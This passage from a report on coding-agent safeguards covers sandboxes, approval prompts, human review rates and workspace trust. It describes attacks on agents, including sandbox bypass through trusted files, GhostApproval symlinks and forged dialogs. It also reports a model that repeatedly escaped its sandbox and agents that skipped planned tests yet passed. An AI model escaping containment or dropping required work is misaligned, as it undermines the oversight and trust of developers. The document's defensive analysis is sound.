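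The two products also handle sandbox failures differently. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing. Organisations that rely on the sandbox should configure Claude Code to refuse to start instead. When Codex uses permission profiles on a Mac, it refuses to run a command if the system cannot enforce the chosen limits. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults supports refusing, though developers may object when their tools stop working.

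Anthropic says that allowing any exit from the sandbox creates a weakness. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the limits, so a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lift them. The first version of Cowork avoided this by running the entire agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so that nothing outside could make an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent could not help diagnose the fault. Anthropic later moved the agent outside and kept only code execution inside.

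### OpenAI's own network policy

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company restricts Codex on its own employees' machines. Codex can connect to destinations the company expects it to need, cannot connect to certain others, and needs approval for any unfamiliar domain. The sample settings allow OpenAI's own domains and Microsoft's login service, and block Pastebin, a site for sharing text. Blocking Pastebin outright, rather than requiring approval, presumably ensures that nobody can approve it in a hurry.

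OpenAI uses Auto-review, which lets a model approve requests that cross the sandbox boundary, such as access to an unfamiliar domain, without involving a person. OpenAI also limits web searches to its own stored index of pages, which reduces the agent's exposure to text that someone has just planted on a live site.

Administrators permit only the read-only and workspace-write modes, and employees cannot override this to get full access. The sample settings make the developer's whole development folder writable, though Codex normally makes only the current project writable. Separate rules let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval. OpenAI seems to have accepted some extra risk in exchange for fewer interruptions.

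That team can see each connection the proxy allowed or refused, along with the user's prompt and the approval decision. OpenAI uses these logs to investigate alerts and to find where the sandbox blocks or prompts too often. It does not say how often this happens, though that figure would help other companies considering the same policy.

### Setup work and broken tools

The main benefit vendors have measured is convenience. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Fewer prompts may make users read the remaining ones more carefully, but the figure does not measure how much damage the sandbox prevented.

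A sandbox is easy to set up on a Mac, which has the necessary system built in. On Linux, users may have to install extra packages, and some versions of Ubuntu also need a change to a security profile. Claude Code's sandbox does not run directly on Windows, so users need a Linux environment inside Windows.

Codex had no Windows sandbox either when Wiesen joined its team in September 2025. Users had to approve nearly every command, including reads, or give Codex full access. Wiesen considered three isolation features that Windows already had. The first suited apps whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent's needs are not. The second would have put the agent in a disposable desktop, separate from the developer's real project and tools, and was missing from home editions of Windows. The third would have opened the project to other untrusted programs on the machine. OpenAI built its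 own sandbox, which needs administrator rights to set up.

Some tools fail inside a working sandbox. Anthropic lists Docker, a program for running software in containers, as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. Jest, a common test runner, can hang unless the user turns off its file watcher. Most database clients cannot connect even to an approved server because they do not use the proxy. On a Mac, Git cannot push over SSH, one of the two usual ways to reach a shared server. The developer in the example could therefore have a properly sandboxed agent and passing login tests but still need an exception to push the fix.

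When a tool fails in the sandbox, the easiest remedy is often to exclude it, which gives it the developer's full access again. Anthropic recommends opening one extra folder or domain instead if that is enough to make the tool work. It also warns against excluding a script inside the project, because the agent can edit the script and then run it without the sandbox's limits.

Network limits create the same pressure. The sample Codex settings in UT Austin's course slides turn network access on, with the comment that "installs fail without it". Students who copy that line get unrestricted network access unless they also set domain rules. Codex's cloud version handles installation better. It downloads the project's dependencies during a setup phase and, by default, disconnects from the network before the agent starts work. This suits a project with a known list of dependencies, but an agent that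 needs a newer library partway through its work can't install it.

Stronger isolation can also interfere with a company's other defences. Business customers asked Anthropic why their security software could not see inside Cowork's virtual machine. The reason was that the isolation used to contain Claude also blocked the software. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but these do not replace live monitoring.

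### Files that other programs trust later

In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security published seven findings about the coding agents Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes the common pattern, in which the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file it had permission to write. A trusted program outside the sandbox, such as the developer's code editor, later acted on that file with the developer's full access. An attack would have to start with prompt injection.

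Pillar sorted the findings into four kinds of mistake. Some vendors listed dangerous files or operations but missed a few. Some treated project settings as plain data, although another program would run commands from them. The third mistake was to approve commands by name from a safe list without checking their options, much as the faulty shell rules in other tools did. The fourth was to let the agent contact Docker's service, which is powerful and ran outside the sandbox.

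Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reports that the vendors have fixed most of the flaws. OpenAI corrected the safe-command list in version 0.95.0 of Codex's command-line tool. The Docker problem affected Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, and all three now have a fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one of the Cursor flaws, which let Cursor run hooks from a project's settings without separate approval until version 3.0.0 fixed it. Google rated two findings in Antigravity as less severe and, according to The Next Web, did not patch them.

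Most of the findings fit the headline claim that nobody broke a sandbox, and they affected products from three companies, which suggests a shared design assumption more than one team's carelessness. The claim is slightly overstated, because one of the Antigravity findings was a way around the macOS sandbox itself, and the Codex flaw came from a bad list of safe commands.

Sandboxes also sometimes fail to contain a model, and a model that works for days has many more chances to find a hole than one that stops after ten minutes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught. According to The Next Web, the model repeatedly got out of its sandbox. OpenAI restored limited access after adding monitoring that follows a whole run.

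Pillar argues that designers should treat an agent's reach as including "everything the agent can write that the host later trusts". Protected paths apply this idea to settings files and startup scripts. But they are a denylist, with the weakness Saltzer and Schroeder described. Any new editor extension may trust a file that isn't on the list, and the vendor has to add that file before an attacker finds it.

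Moving more of the developer's tools behind the same boundary reduces this problem. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares several ways to do this. The built-in shell sandbox leaves Claude Code's file tools, hooks and connected servers outside, and Anthropic says it is not enough by itself for unattended work. A separate program, still in beta, can run all of Claude Code in the same kind of sandbox. A development container can also hold the project and its tools, so a file that exploits one of those tools does its damage inside the container. A virtual machine gives the strongest separation but takes the most effort to set up. If the network is open, anything the agent can read can still leak from any of these environments, and OpenAI warns that a malicious project could steal Codex's own credentials from a container in which Codex has full access.

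Protected paths can't cover a coding agent's main output, which is code for somebody to run. After the agent repairs the login test, the developer will probably run it again in an ordinary terminal, outside the sandbox and with full access. The sandbox can't make those test files read-only because the agent's job was to edit them. The developer has to read the changes first or run the tests in another isolated environment.

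## What an approval prompt shows

Rules and sandboxes leave some decisions to a person, who often has little information besides the approval prompt. The developer in the earlier example may have been reading email while the agent repaired the login test, and must then decide whether to let it push. To decide sensibly, the developer needs to know what the action will actually affect, everything it will do, whether anyone can undo it, and where any data will go.

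For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Participants said their decisions about whether to let an agent act depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where the agent was running. They were stricter about sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task. Because these are self-reports, they are better evidence of what a prompt should contain than of what developers read in one.

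### What current prompts display

For a file edit, a prompt can show nearly the whole effect, because the agent's request contains the new text. Products often display the edit as a diff, which marks the lines that would change. The effect of a shell command is harder to show. Claude Code's prompt gives only the command and a one-line description of it. According to OpenOxide's *Approval Flow*, a third-party account of Codex's code, Codex's prompt lists the command, the folder it will run in and sometimes a reason or details of network access. These details identify the program that will start, but the person has to work out what it will do.

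Claude Code used to treat one common text-editing command like a file edit and show a simulated preview of the result. In October 2026, Anthropic switched the command to the ordinary shell prompt and began running it exactly as written. The developer now approves the same text that the shell receives, but the preview was easier to read, and Claude Code's undo feature no longer reverses these edits.

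Approval prompts give the least information about whether the user can reverse an action. The example prompt in Anthropic's documentation doesn't mention this. Rerunning the tests is harmless in most projects, but a push reaches colleagues at once and Claude Code's snapshots can't undo it. Both requests appear in the same kind of box. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make reversibility clearer.

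Some products show where data would go. NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval before an AI agent* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which runs agents in a sandbox. When an agent tries to reach an unlisted server, NemoClaw blocks the connection and shows the operator the server, the port and the program making the request, but not what the program would send.

Claude Code briefly had a prompt about the content of a transfer. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic added a check that asked users before a web or shell tool call sent their account email address over the network. Six days later, it replaced the prompt with a much narrower automatic refusal, so that other commands and scheduled runs would no longer stop for approval. Many legitimate transfers contain an email address, so users probably tired of the prompt quickly.

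A prompt also has to make clear what else the answer will permit. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that choice would allow. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates* (2026) reports that an August release made the dialog's wording match the permission it grants. The same release fixed a bug in which pressing Shift+Tab while writing a comment on a proposed edit approved that edit and all further edits for the session. Since 30 October, Claude Code has also stopped users from approving a recently blocked call that they can't read in full, even if the only problem is a short terminal window.

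How long a permission lasts can be just as unclear to someone answering a prompt. Michael and Roesner found that Claude Cowork offered no way to revoke access to a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without the access, but old ones kept it if the user reopened them.

A developer who rejects a command may object only to that command or to the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish between the two. Claude Code lets the user attach a comment to a refusal, and the agent then continues with the comment as its explanation. That helps, but a developer who wants to rule out an approach permanently needs a deny rule, if a rule can express it.

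### Asking first and offering an undo

Some approval prompts block an action until the user answers, while others appear after the agent has acted and offer to undo the result. According to Microsoft's guide to Copilot's agent mode, Copilot waits for confirmation before it runs a terminal command or uses a tool that isn't built in, but it streams edits into the editor, where the user keeps or discards them.

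Undo is reasonable for ordinary source code, because a bad line usually does nothing until somebody runs it, and most people would rather read one finished change than approve it in twenty pieces. But some files, such as one that controls who may log in to the machine, take effect as soon as the agent saves them. Somebody may have used the new access to log in before the developer clicks "Undo".

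An undo button may also cover less than the user thinks. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that the review list in VS Code tracks only changes from supported editing tools, not those made through terminal commands and scripts. A developer who undoes everything on the list may therefore still have altered files. Staging a change for the next Git commit counts as keeping it.

Since the August 2025 release, Copilot in VS Code has asked before editing certain sensitive files (GitHub, 2025). Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* cautions that this check does not restrict access to the file system or guarantee a prompt in every permission mode.

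### GhostApproval

An approval prompt is little use if it describes the wrong action. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, reports tests of six coding tools on projects containing a symbolic link that looked like an ordinary project file but led to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's machine. All six tools could be led to write to the sensitive file through the link, and in the worst case an attacker could then run code on the machine.

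| Tool | What the user saw in Wiz's test | When the tool wrote the file | Position on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt naming the project file | After approval | Anthropic had rejected the report; current versions warned the user |
| Cursor | A diff naming the project file | After approval | Fix in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt naming the project file | After approval | Fix in version 1.19.6 |
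| Amazon Q Developer | An undo option | Before the user could answer | Fix in language server 1.69.0 |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons | Before the buttons appeared | No fix |
| Augment | No prompt | Without asking | No fix |

Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity gave users a chance to refuse the edit, but their prompts described it wrongly. Even a careful reader would have approved it, since nothing on the screen looked odd. In Claude Code, the model's reasoning had already identified the file as something more sensitive, but the prompt still showed the harmless name, presumably because the harness took it from the path in the tool call. Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, reports that Anthropic disputed whether this was a vulnerability.

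An attacker can also tamper with the dialog itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* describes research from December 2025 in which forged or manipulated prompts made dangerous commands look harmless.

### Three corrections

Wiz asks vendors to work out where a link leads before displaying the prompt, to mark any write that would land outside the project, and to write nothing until the user has approved it. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* dates the underlying weakness to the early days of Unix. UT Austin's course slides illustrate the first of these measures with a folder inside the project that appears to hold its exports but links to payroll records outside it. In that example, the harness follows the link first, finds that the real location is outside the project, and refuses.

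Claude Code now applies the first two corrections to its file tools. If the agent asks to edit a link, the tool refuses and directs the agent to the real file, so the next request names that file. If a folder along the path is a link that leads outside the project, any prompt for the write names the true location. In auto mode, such a write goes to the user for approval instead of the automatic reviewer, unless an allow rule covers it. The tool checks the location again when it opens the file, in case the path has changed since the approval.

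A setting added on 30 October 2026 blocks the file tools from writing outside the working folders in every permission mode. It does not cover shell commands, so a user who wants the same limit on them needs the sandbox.

It is unclear when Claude Code was first fixed. Anthropic told Wiz that a link warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz sent its report, but Wiz's summary of findings lists a later version, 2.1.42, for Claude Code.

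The update *agent: Prompt for permission for symlinks outside the project* makes Zed, an open-source code editor, ask for permission when a link leads outside the project. The user can approve only that one occasion.

The other vendors' changes are less clear. Wiz lists Cursor and Antigravity as fixed but does not describe their new prompts. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) attributes the Amazon Q fault to missing validation of links, which version 1.69.0 of its language server corrects. The advisory does not mention when the tool writes. Validating links would stop this attack even if Amazon Q still saved ordinary edits before the user answered, so the fix is not evidence that Amazon adopted the third correction. Windsurf most obviously needed that correction and had no fix when Wiz published.

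### When the prompt is accurate

Suppose the agent asks to delete old build output and recompile the project. The prompt shows the full command, there are no misleading links, and the harness waits for an answer. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this request is harmless in one project and disastrous in another. The first project's build instructions delete only files that the compiler can regenerate, while the second's delete the source code and the project's history. An accurate prompt would look the same in both projects because the command is the same.

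A developer could read the build instructions before answering. That would work here, but elsewhere the instructions may start a script that starts another, or a compiled program that nobody can read easily. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, draws on earlier research on permission prompts to note that displaying a request does not ensure that users understand it.

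Wu and colleagues propose running a command before deciding whether to approve it. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of an isolated container, runs the command there with the network off, and records what happens. A reviewing model reads a short report of the files changed, the secrets read and the connections attempted. Caper keeps the result if the model approves and restores the snapshot otherwise. This avoids the usual problem with undoing a command, because the effects stay in the container until the review is complete.

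To test this, Caper's designers built 102 pairs of tasks in which the request and command were the same but the program behind the command was harmful in one and harmless in the other. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless versions. The test favours Caper because its designers hid the harm from anyone who read only the command. On 682 tasks that they did not design, the harm rate was 6.7% with Caper and 14.8% with the best rival, a smaller but still large gap.

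Those results come from a model reading the reports, and people might do worse or better. Caper can also rehearse only actions whose effects stay inside the container, such as the build. It can't undo a push to the team's server. And a list of deleted files doesn't show whether the user wanted them deleted.

Some consequences arise only from several actions together. For example, an agent might read a password in a settings file and later push it to a public project, and every prompt along the way could be accurate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving actions one at a time cannot reveal such a consequence, and that a full log reveals it only if a reviewer pieces the events together. It proposes a Cumulative Consent Ledger, which tracks where data came from and organises the record around the workflow that the pending action would complete.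 In this example, the push prompt would restate the user's request, warn that the push would publish the password, and let the user check the evidence for that warning.

Better information takes longer to read, though. Caper has a target of four kilobytes per report, which is much smaller than the raw record of a command but still about 600 words of prose. A model can read that much before every command, but a developer who gets dozens of prompts a day probably won't. A prompt written for people would therefore have to leave out most of the report and keep the right parts.

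## How carefully people review agent actions

An approval prompt can stop a dangerous action only if the person answering it reads and understands it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. The company attributes this high rate to approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude presents for approval.

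### What an acceptance rate can show

Even a careful reviewer could have a 97% acceptance rate. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, someone who reads everything and refuses only the dangerous prompts accepts 99.9% of prompts, while someone who accepts everything without looking accepts 100%. The two rates are almost identical, although only the first person catches the dangerous prompts.

Anthropic does not report what share of prompts are for dangerous actions, though it thinks most are for safe, routine commands. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the nearest figure, an estimate that 0.8% of agent actions through the company's API (its service for other developers' software) were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Users presumably wanted most of those. If dangerous actions are that rare, most of the 3% of prompts that users refuse are for harmless actions,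 which they refuse for other reasons, such as preferring a different approach.

The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may propose fewer bad commands. People who dislike prompts can also switch to auto or bypass mode, and then the figure no longer includes them.

The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that users don't accept everything Claude Code shows them, but it doesn't show how often they catch dangerous actions either. Rejecting a plan is an easy way to ask for a better one before the agent has done any work, so a developer might reject three drafts without seeing anything dangerous. Measuring how often people catch dangerous commands would require a test that shows them some.

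### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To test how carefully people review agent actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

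The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode caught 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both reviewers would have caught 943 commands, barely more than auto mode caught alone, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. That is about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. Six refusals is a small number, but it suggests that the commands auto mode missed were also hard for people to spot, which weakens the case for relying on a person to catch what an automatic reviewer misses.

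The testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, some of the fall could come from testers who click through prompts quickly, because they reach more of the later prompts.

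Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Part of the reason may be that each tester saw only one dangerous command. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, a study of breast cancer screening, found that when 1% of cases had cancer, clinicians missed cancers that they found when half the cases did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the same problem among airport security staff and notes that most attempts to reduce it have had little success. Reading a command is different from searching an image, so the comparison is loose. If it holds, users of a safer agent would miss a larger share of its dangerous requests, because they would see fewer of them.

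### How far the result reaches

Anthropic commissioned this experiment on its own product and published the result in the post announcing auto mode as the default. The post does not list the commands. It also does not say how often the testers or auto mode wrongly blocked an action in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked every action would have scored 100%.

The testers had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. Some may have read the dangerous command and approved it because the environment was disposable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. On the other hand, the testers may have been more careful because they knew somebody was evaluating them. On balance, developers working on their own production systems probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands,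 but the experiment can't show how many more.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm as serious as deleting rows from a production database occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Unlike the testers, these users had real work at stake. However, they chose their own modes, and people doing riskier work may have chosen differently. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

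An independent study found that people performed much better under easier conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third were for something the user had not requested. A coding agent's prompts are harder to read and far more numerous, and they rarely contain anything bad.

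Even so, those participants approved about 40% of the unrequested actions. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since someone might want a lounge pass they hadn't asked for. Another group in Yan's study could set standing rules before the day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who choose to be asked about an action may still approve it without examining it.

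The programmer Simon Willison accepted Anthropic's conclusion that constant approvals don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and in March it called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The tester experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured how people usually review commands, not how well they can when they concentrate.

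### What developers say they do

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. Salerno and colleagues interviewed their 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the answers to design a survey, which they shared through industry contacts, social media and Reddit. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher.

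Developers gave some reasons in the interviews. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of working faster. Another stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, and a third described skipping review altogether to meet a deadline three hours away. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn vendors against treating repeated approval as evidence of a user's preference. A tool that learns from a user's clicks may start automatically approving actions that the user approved out of exhaustion.

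People also review requests more closely when they look risky. In the survey, 76.6% said they paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to limit the effort of reviewing, but it depends on recognising a risky request at a glance.

In August and September 2026, researchers at North Carolina State University and the University of Oklahoma surveyed developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They recruited through LinkedIn, personal referrals and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They kept 203 of 583 submissions, discarding most of the rest because respondents had finished implausibly fast. The remaining developers had used coding agents for a median of 12 months, and about half used them daily.

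The survey asked developers how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one kind. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

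Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more actions, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless, but it suggests that warning developers about risky agents won't be enough to make them read prompts.

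Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve actions without careful review in four of the seven categories, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Diffs may help by giving developers something concrete to check, or developers who inspect them may be more careful in general.

These are developers' own accounts of their habits, and approving a familiar command without studying it can be reasonable. The survey also had no question about allow rules, so some respondents may have approved routine commands in advance, while others may still have been approving each one when prompted.

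### Interrupting the agent

Some developers stop answering prompts and watch the agent instead. In Anthropic's usage data from February 2026, newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

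That is plausible, but few of the interruptions seem to be about danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive. The survey of 203 developers found a similar pattern: 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching an agent works well when it spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but is much less useful against a deletion that finishes in a second.

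### Reviewing plans and finished code

A developer can also review the agent's work before it starts or after it ends. Each kind of review covers some problems that the others miss:

| What the person reviews | Can catch | Cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| One action, just before it runs | A command that is clearly wrong or has the wrong target | Effects that the command's text doesn't reveal, or harm from several actions together |
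| A plan, before work begins | A misunderstood request or work that nobody wanted | Commands the plan leaves out and later departures from it |
| Finished code | Faulty code and unnecessary changes | A deletion or leak that has already happened outside the code |

If the agent in the earlier example proposes to replace the whole login system, the developer can reject that plan in one answer. If the developer reviews each action separately instead, they might see thirty prompts, each of which looks reasonable alone. This probably explains some of the difference between the rejection rates for plans and for prompts.

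People don't necessarily read plans closely. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or went straight past them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result. One practitioner said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

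Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, a tool that marks the assumptions and decisions in a plan and lets the developer comment on each. They asked 16 developers to plan one feature with Waypoint and another with the built-in plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Participants spent an average of 18 minutes reviewing and revising a plan with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes in plan mode. They made 83 separate requests and comments with Waypoint and 54 without it, and the extra ones mostly concerned testing and how the software should behave. They also felt more ready to let the agent proceed after using Waypoint, but they did not score significantly better on a three-question quiz about the plan and the code. Waypoint may have raised their confidence more than their understanding, though such a short quiz with 16 people could easily miss a real improvement.

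Approving a plan doesn't force the agent to follow it. The researchers had agents carry out all 32 plans and checked whether they followed the changes that participants had requested. With the built-in plan modes, the agents followed 11 of 18, and most of the failures were tests or final checks that the agent never carried out. With Waypoint, which requires the agent to record evidence for each criterion, they followed 31 of 33. One plan-mode implementation left out the planned web and mobile changes but still passed all the researchers' tests, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the omission.

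Finished code is usually reviewed through a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project's shared code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub and found that 61% received no review. Of those that were reviewed, 59% had only AI reviewers and 10% had only human ones. In projects with both agent and human pull requests, people took part in reviewing similar shares of each, about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the human ones. However, about a quarter of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on human work.

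Reviewers also seem to grow more lenient towards agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that neither the calendar date nor the size of the code change accounted for the effect, which weakens the explanation that agents improved over those months. Reviewers may still have learned which tasks to give an agent, and neither analysis shows that they approved more faulty code.

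Even diligent reviewers struggle with the amount of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI research projects, human comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests that used AI and to 46% for the others, so reviewers were spreading their attention more thinly across both groups. In the survey of 203 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents, and half admitted to sometimes approving code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

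Even a perfect code review covers only what ended up in the code. If the agent's push failed and it searched the machine for another password, the diff would show only the repair to the login test. A log of the agent's actions would show the search, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that only 20% of developers logged or audited agents' actions.

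## Trust in project folders, settings files and plugins

When a developer first opens a project in Claude Code, they see a dialog for indicating whether they trust the folder. Trusting it is a one-time statement that the project is safe to work in, known as workspace trust. This is broader than answering any approval prompt, because it affects which of the project's own settings take effect. Some of those settings remove later approval prompts, and others run programs without prompting the developer.

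### A repository as a source of settings

A repository holds a project's files and their Git history. The agent works on these files, but they can also include settings for the harness. Teams put settings files there so that everyone who downloads the project gets the same ban on reading the .env file, hook that tidies the code after each edit, and connection to the bug tracker. But anyone who can get a change into the repository can also influence the rules for every agent that works in it. If the developer in the earlier example downloads a stranger's login library to repair its tests, the stranger has written part of the agent's policy.

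Claude Code handles each kind of project content differently in an interactive session:

| What the project supplies | What it can do | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Deny and ask rules | Restrict the agent | None; they apply at once |
| Allow rules | Let matching actions run without a prompt | Apply only after the user trusts the folder |
| Extra working folders | Let the agent use files outside the project | The same |
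| Hooks and helper commands | Run programs on the developer's machine | The same |
| MCP servers | Start or contact outside tools | A separate question about the servers |
| Starting mode | Changes how often Claude Code asks | Cannot select auto or bypass mode |
| Instruction file | Tells the model how to work on the project | Cannot change what the harness permits |

Applying a project's restrictions before the developer trusts its folder makes sense, because a stranger's deny rule can at worst make the agent less useful. MCP servers need separate approval, presumably because connecting one can mean starting a program specified in the repository. A developer who trusts the folder can still refuse the server.

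Despite the limit on starting modes, a project can still override the user's default and start terminal sessions in the mode that accepts file edits. If a project's settings specify auto mode, Anthropic says the setting has no effect, but Claude Code then uses its built-in default instead of the user's. In recent terminal sessions the built-in default is auto mode, so the session still seems to start in that mode. A developer who wants Manual mode in an unfamiliar project can select it when starting the session, which overrides every settings file.

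Instruction files also affect permissions indirectly. In auto mode, Claude Code strips file contents and command output from what it sends to the automatic reviewer, so that text planted in them can't influence the reviewer directly. But it still sends the instruction file, which a stranger may have written.

### What a yes covers

The trust dialog lists the allow rules and extra folders that the project would add. If the user moves a running session to an untrusted folder, the dialog also lists the hooks and helper commands that the move would activate. Before version 2.1.246, the trust prompt for such a move listed none of this.

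When a user agrees to trust a folder in a repository, that trust covers the whole repository except any other repository nested inside it, such as a library included with its own history. Outside a repository, trust covers the folder and its subfolders, but it doesn't activate allow rules that a subfolder supplies. Claude Code saves the user's answer for later sessions, except in the home folder, where trust lasts only for the current session. This exception is reasonable because nearly everything a person downloads ends up somewhere below the home folder.

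Claude Code ties trust to the folder's location, not to the files in it. If a colleague adds a hook to the repository next month, the developer's earlier yes to the trust dialog appears to cover it. The developer also answers the dialog before they or the agent have read any of the project. Anthropic's experiment with hired testers measured how people review commands, so it doesn't show how many read the list in a trust dialog. Careless answers matter more if a vendor holds the user responsible for whatever follows a yes.

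Claude Code has a local settings file for the developer's private choices, including their "don't ask again" answers, and normally applies its rules without the trust step. Because a repository could include a file of the same name, Claude Code treats the local file as the project's if Git tracks it or if the settings folder is a symbolic link. Claude Code has to run Git to check whether the file is tracked, and it waits for trust before doing so unless it is in the user's own configuration folder.

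Git can run programs that a repository's configuration names. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight such flaws across seven coding agents. Four of the flaws were still unpatched when the article appeared in September. A harness that runs Git just to check a project's state may run one of these programs before the user has trusted the project.

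### Code that ran before the user answered

A trust dialog protects the user only if the harness does nothing risky with the folder before the user accepts. This is difficult because the harness has to read the project's settings to determine what the dialog should list. Claude Code has failed at this several times. In CVE-2025-59536, a fault in the startup dialog let a project's code run before the user accepted, which Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.111. In CVE-2026-21852, a project's settings could make Claude Code send the user's Anthropic API key to someone else's server before the dialog appeared, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.0.65.

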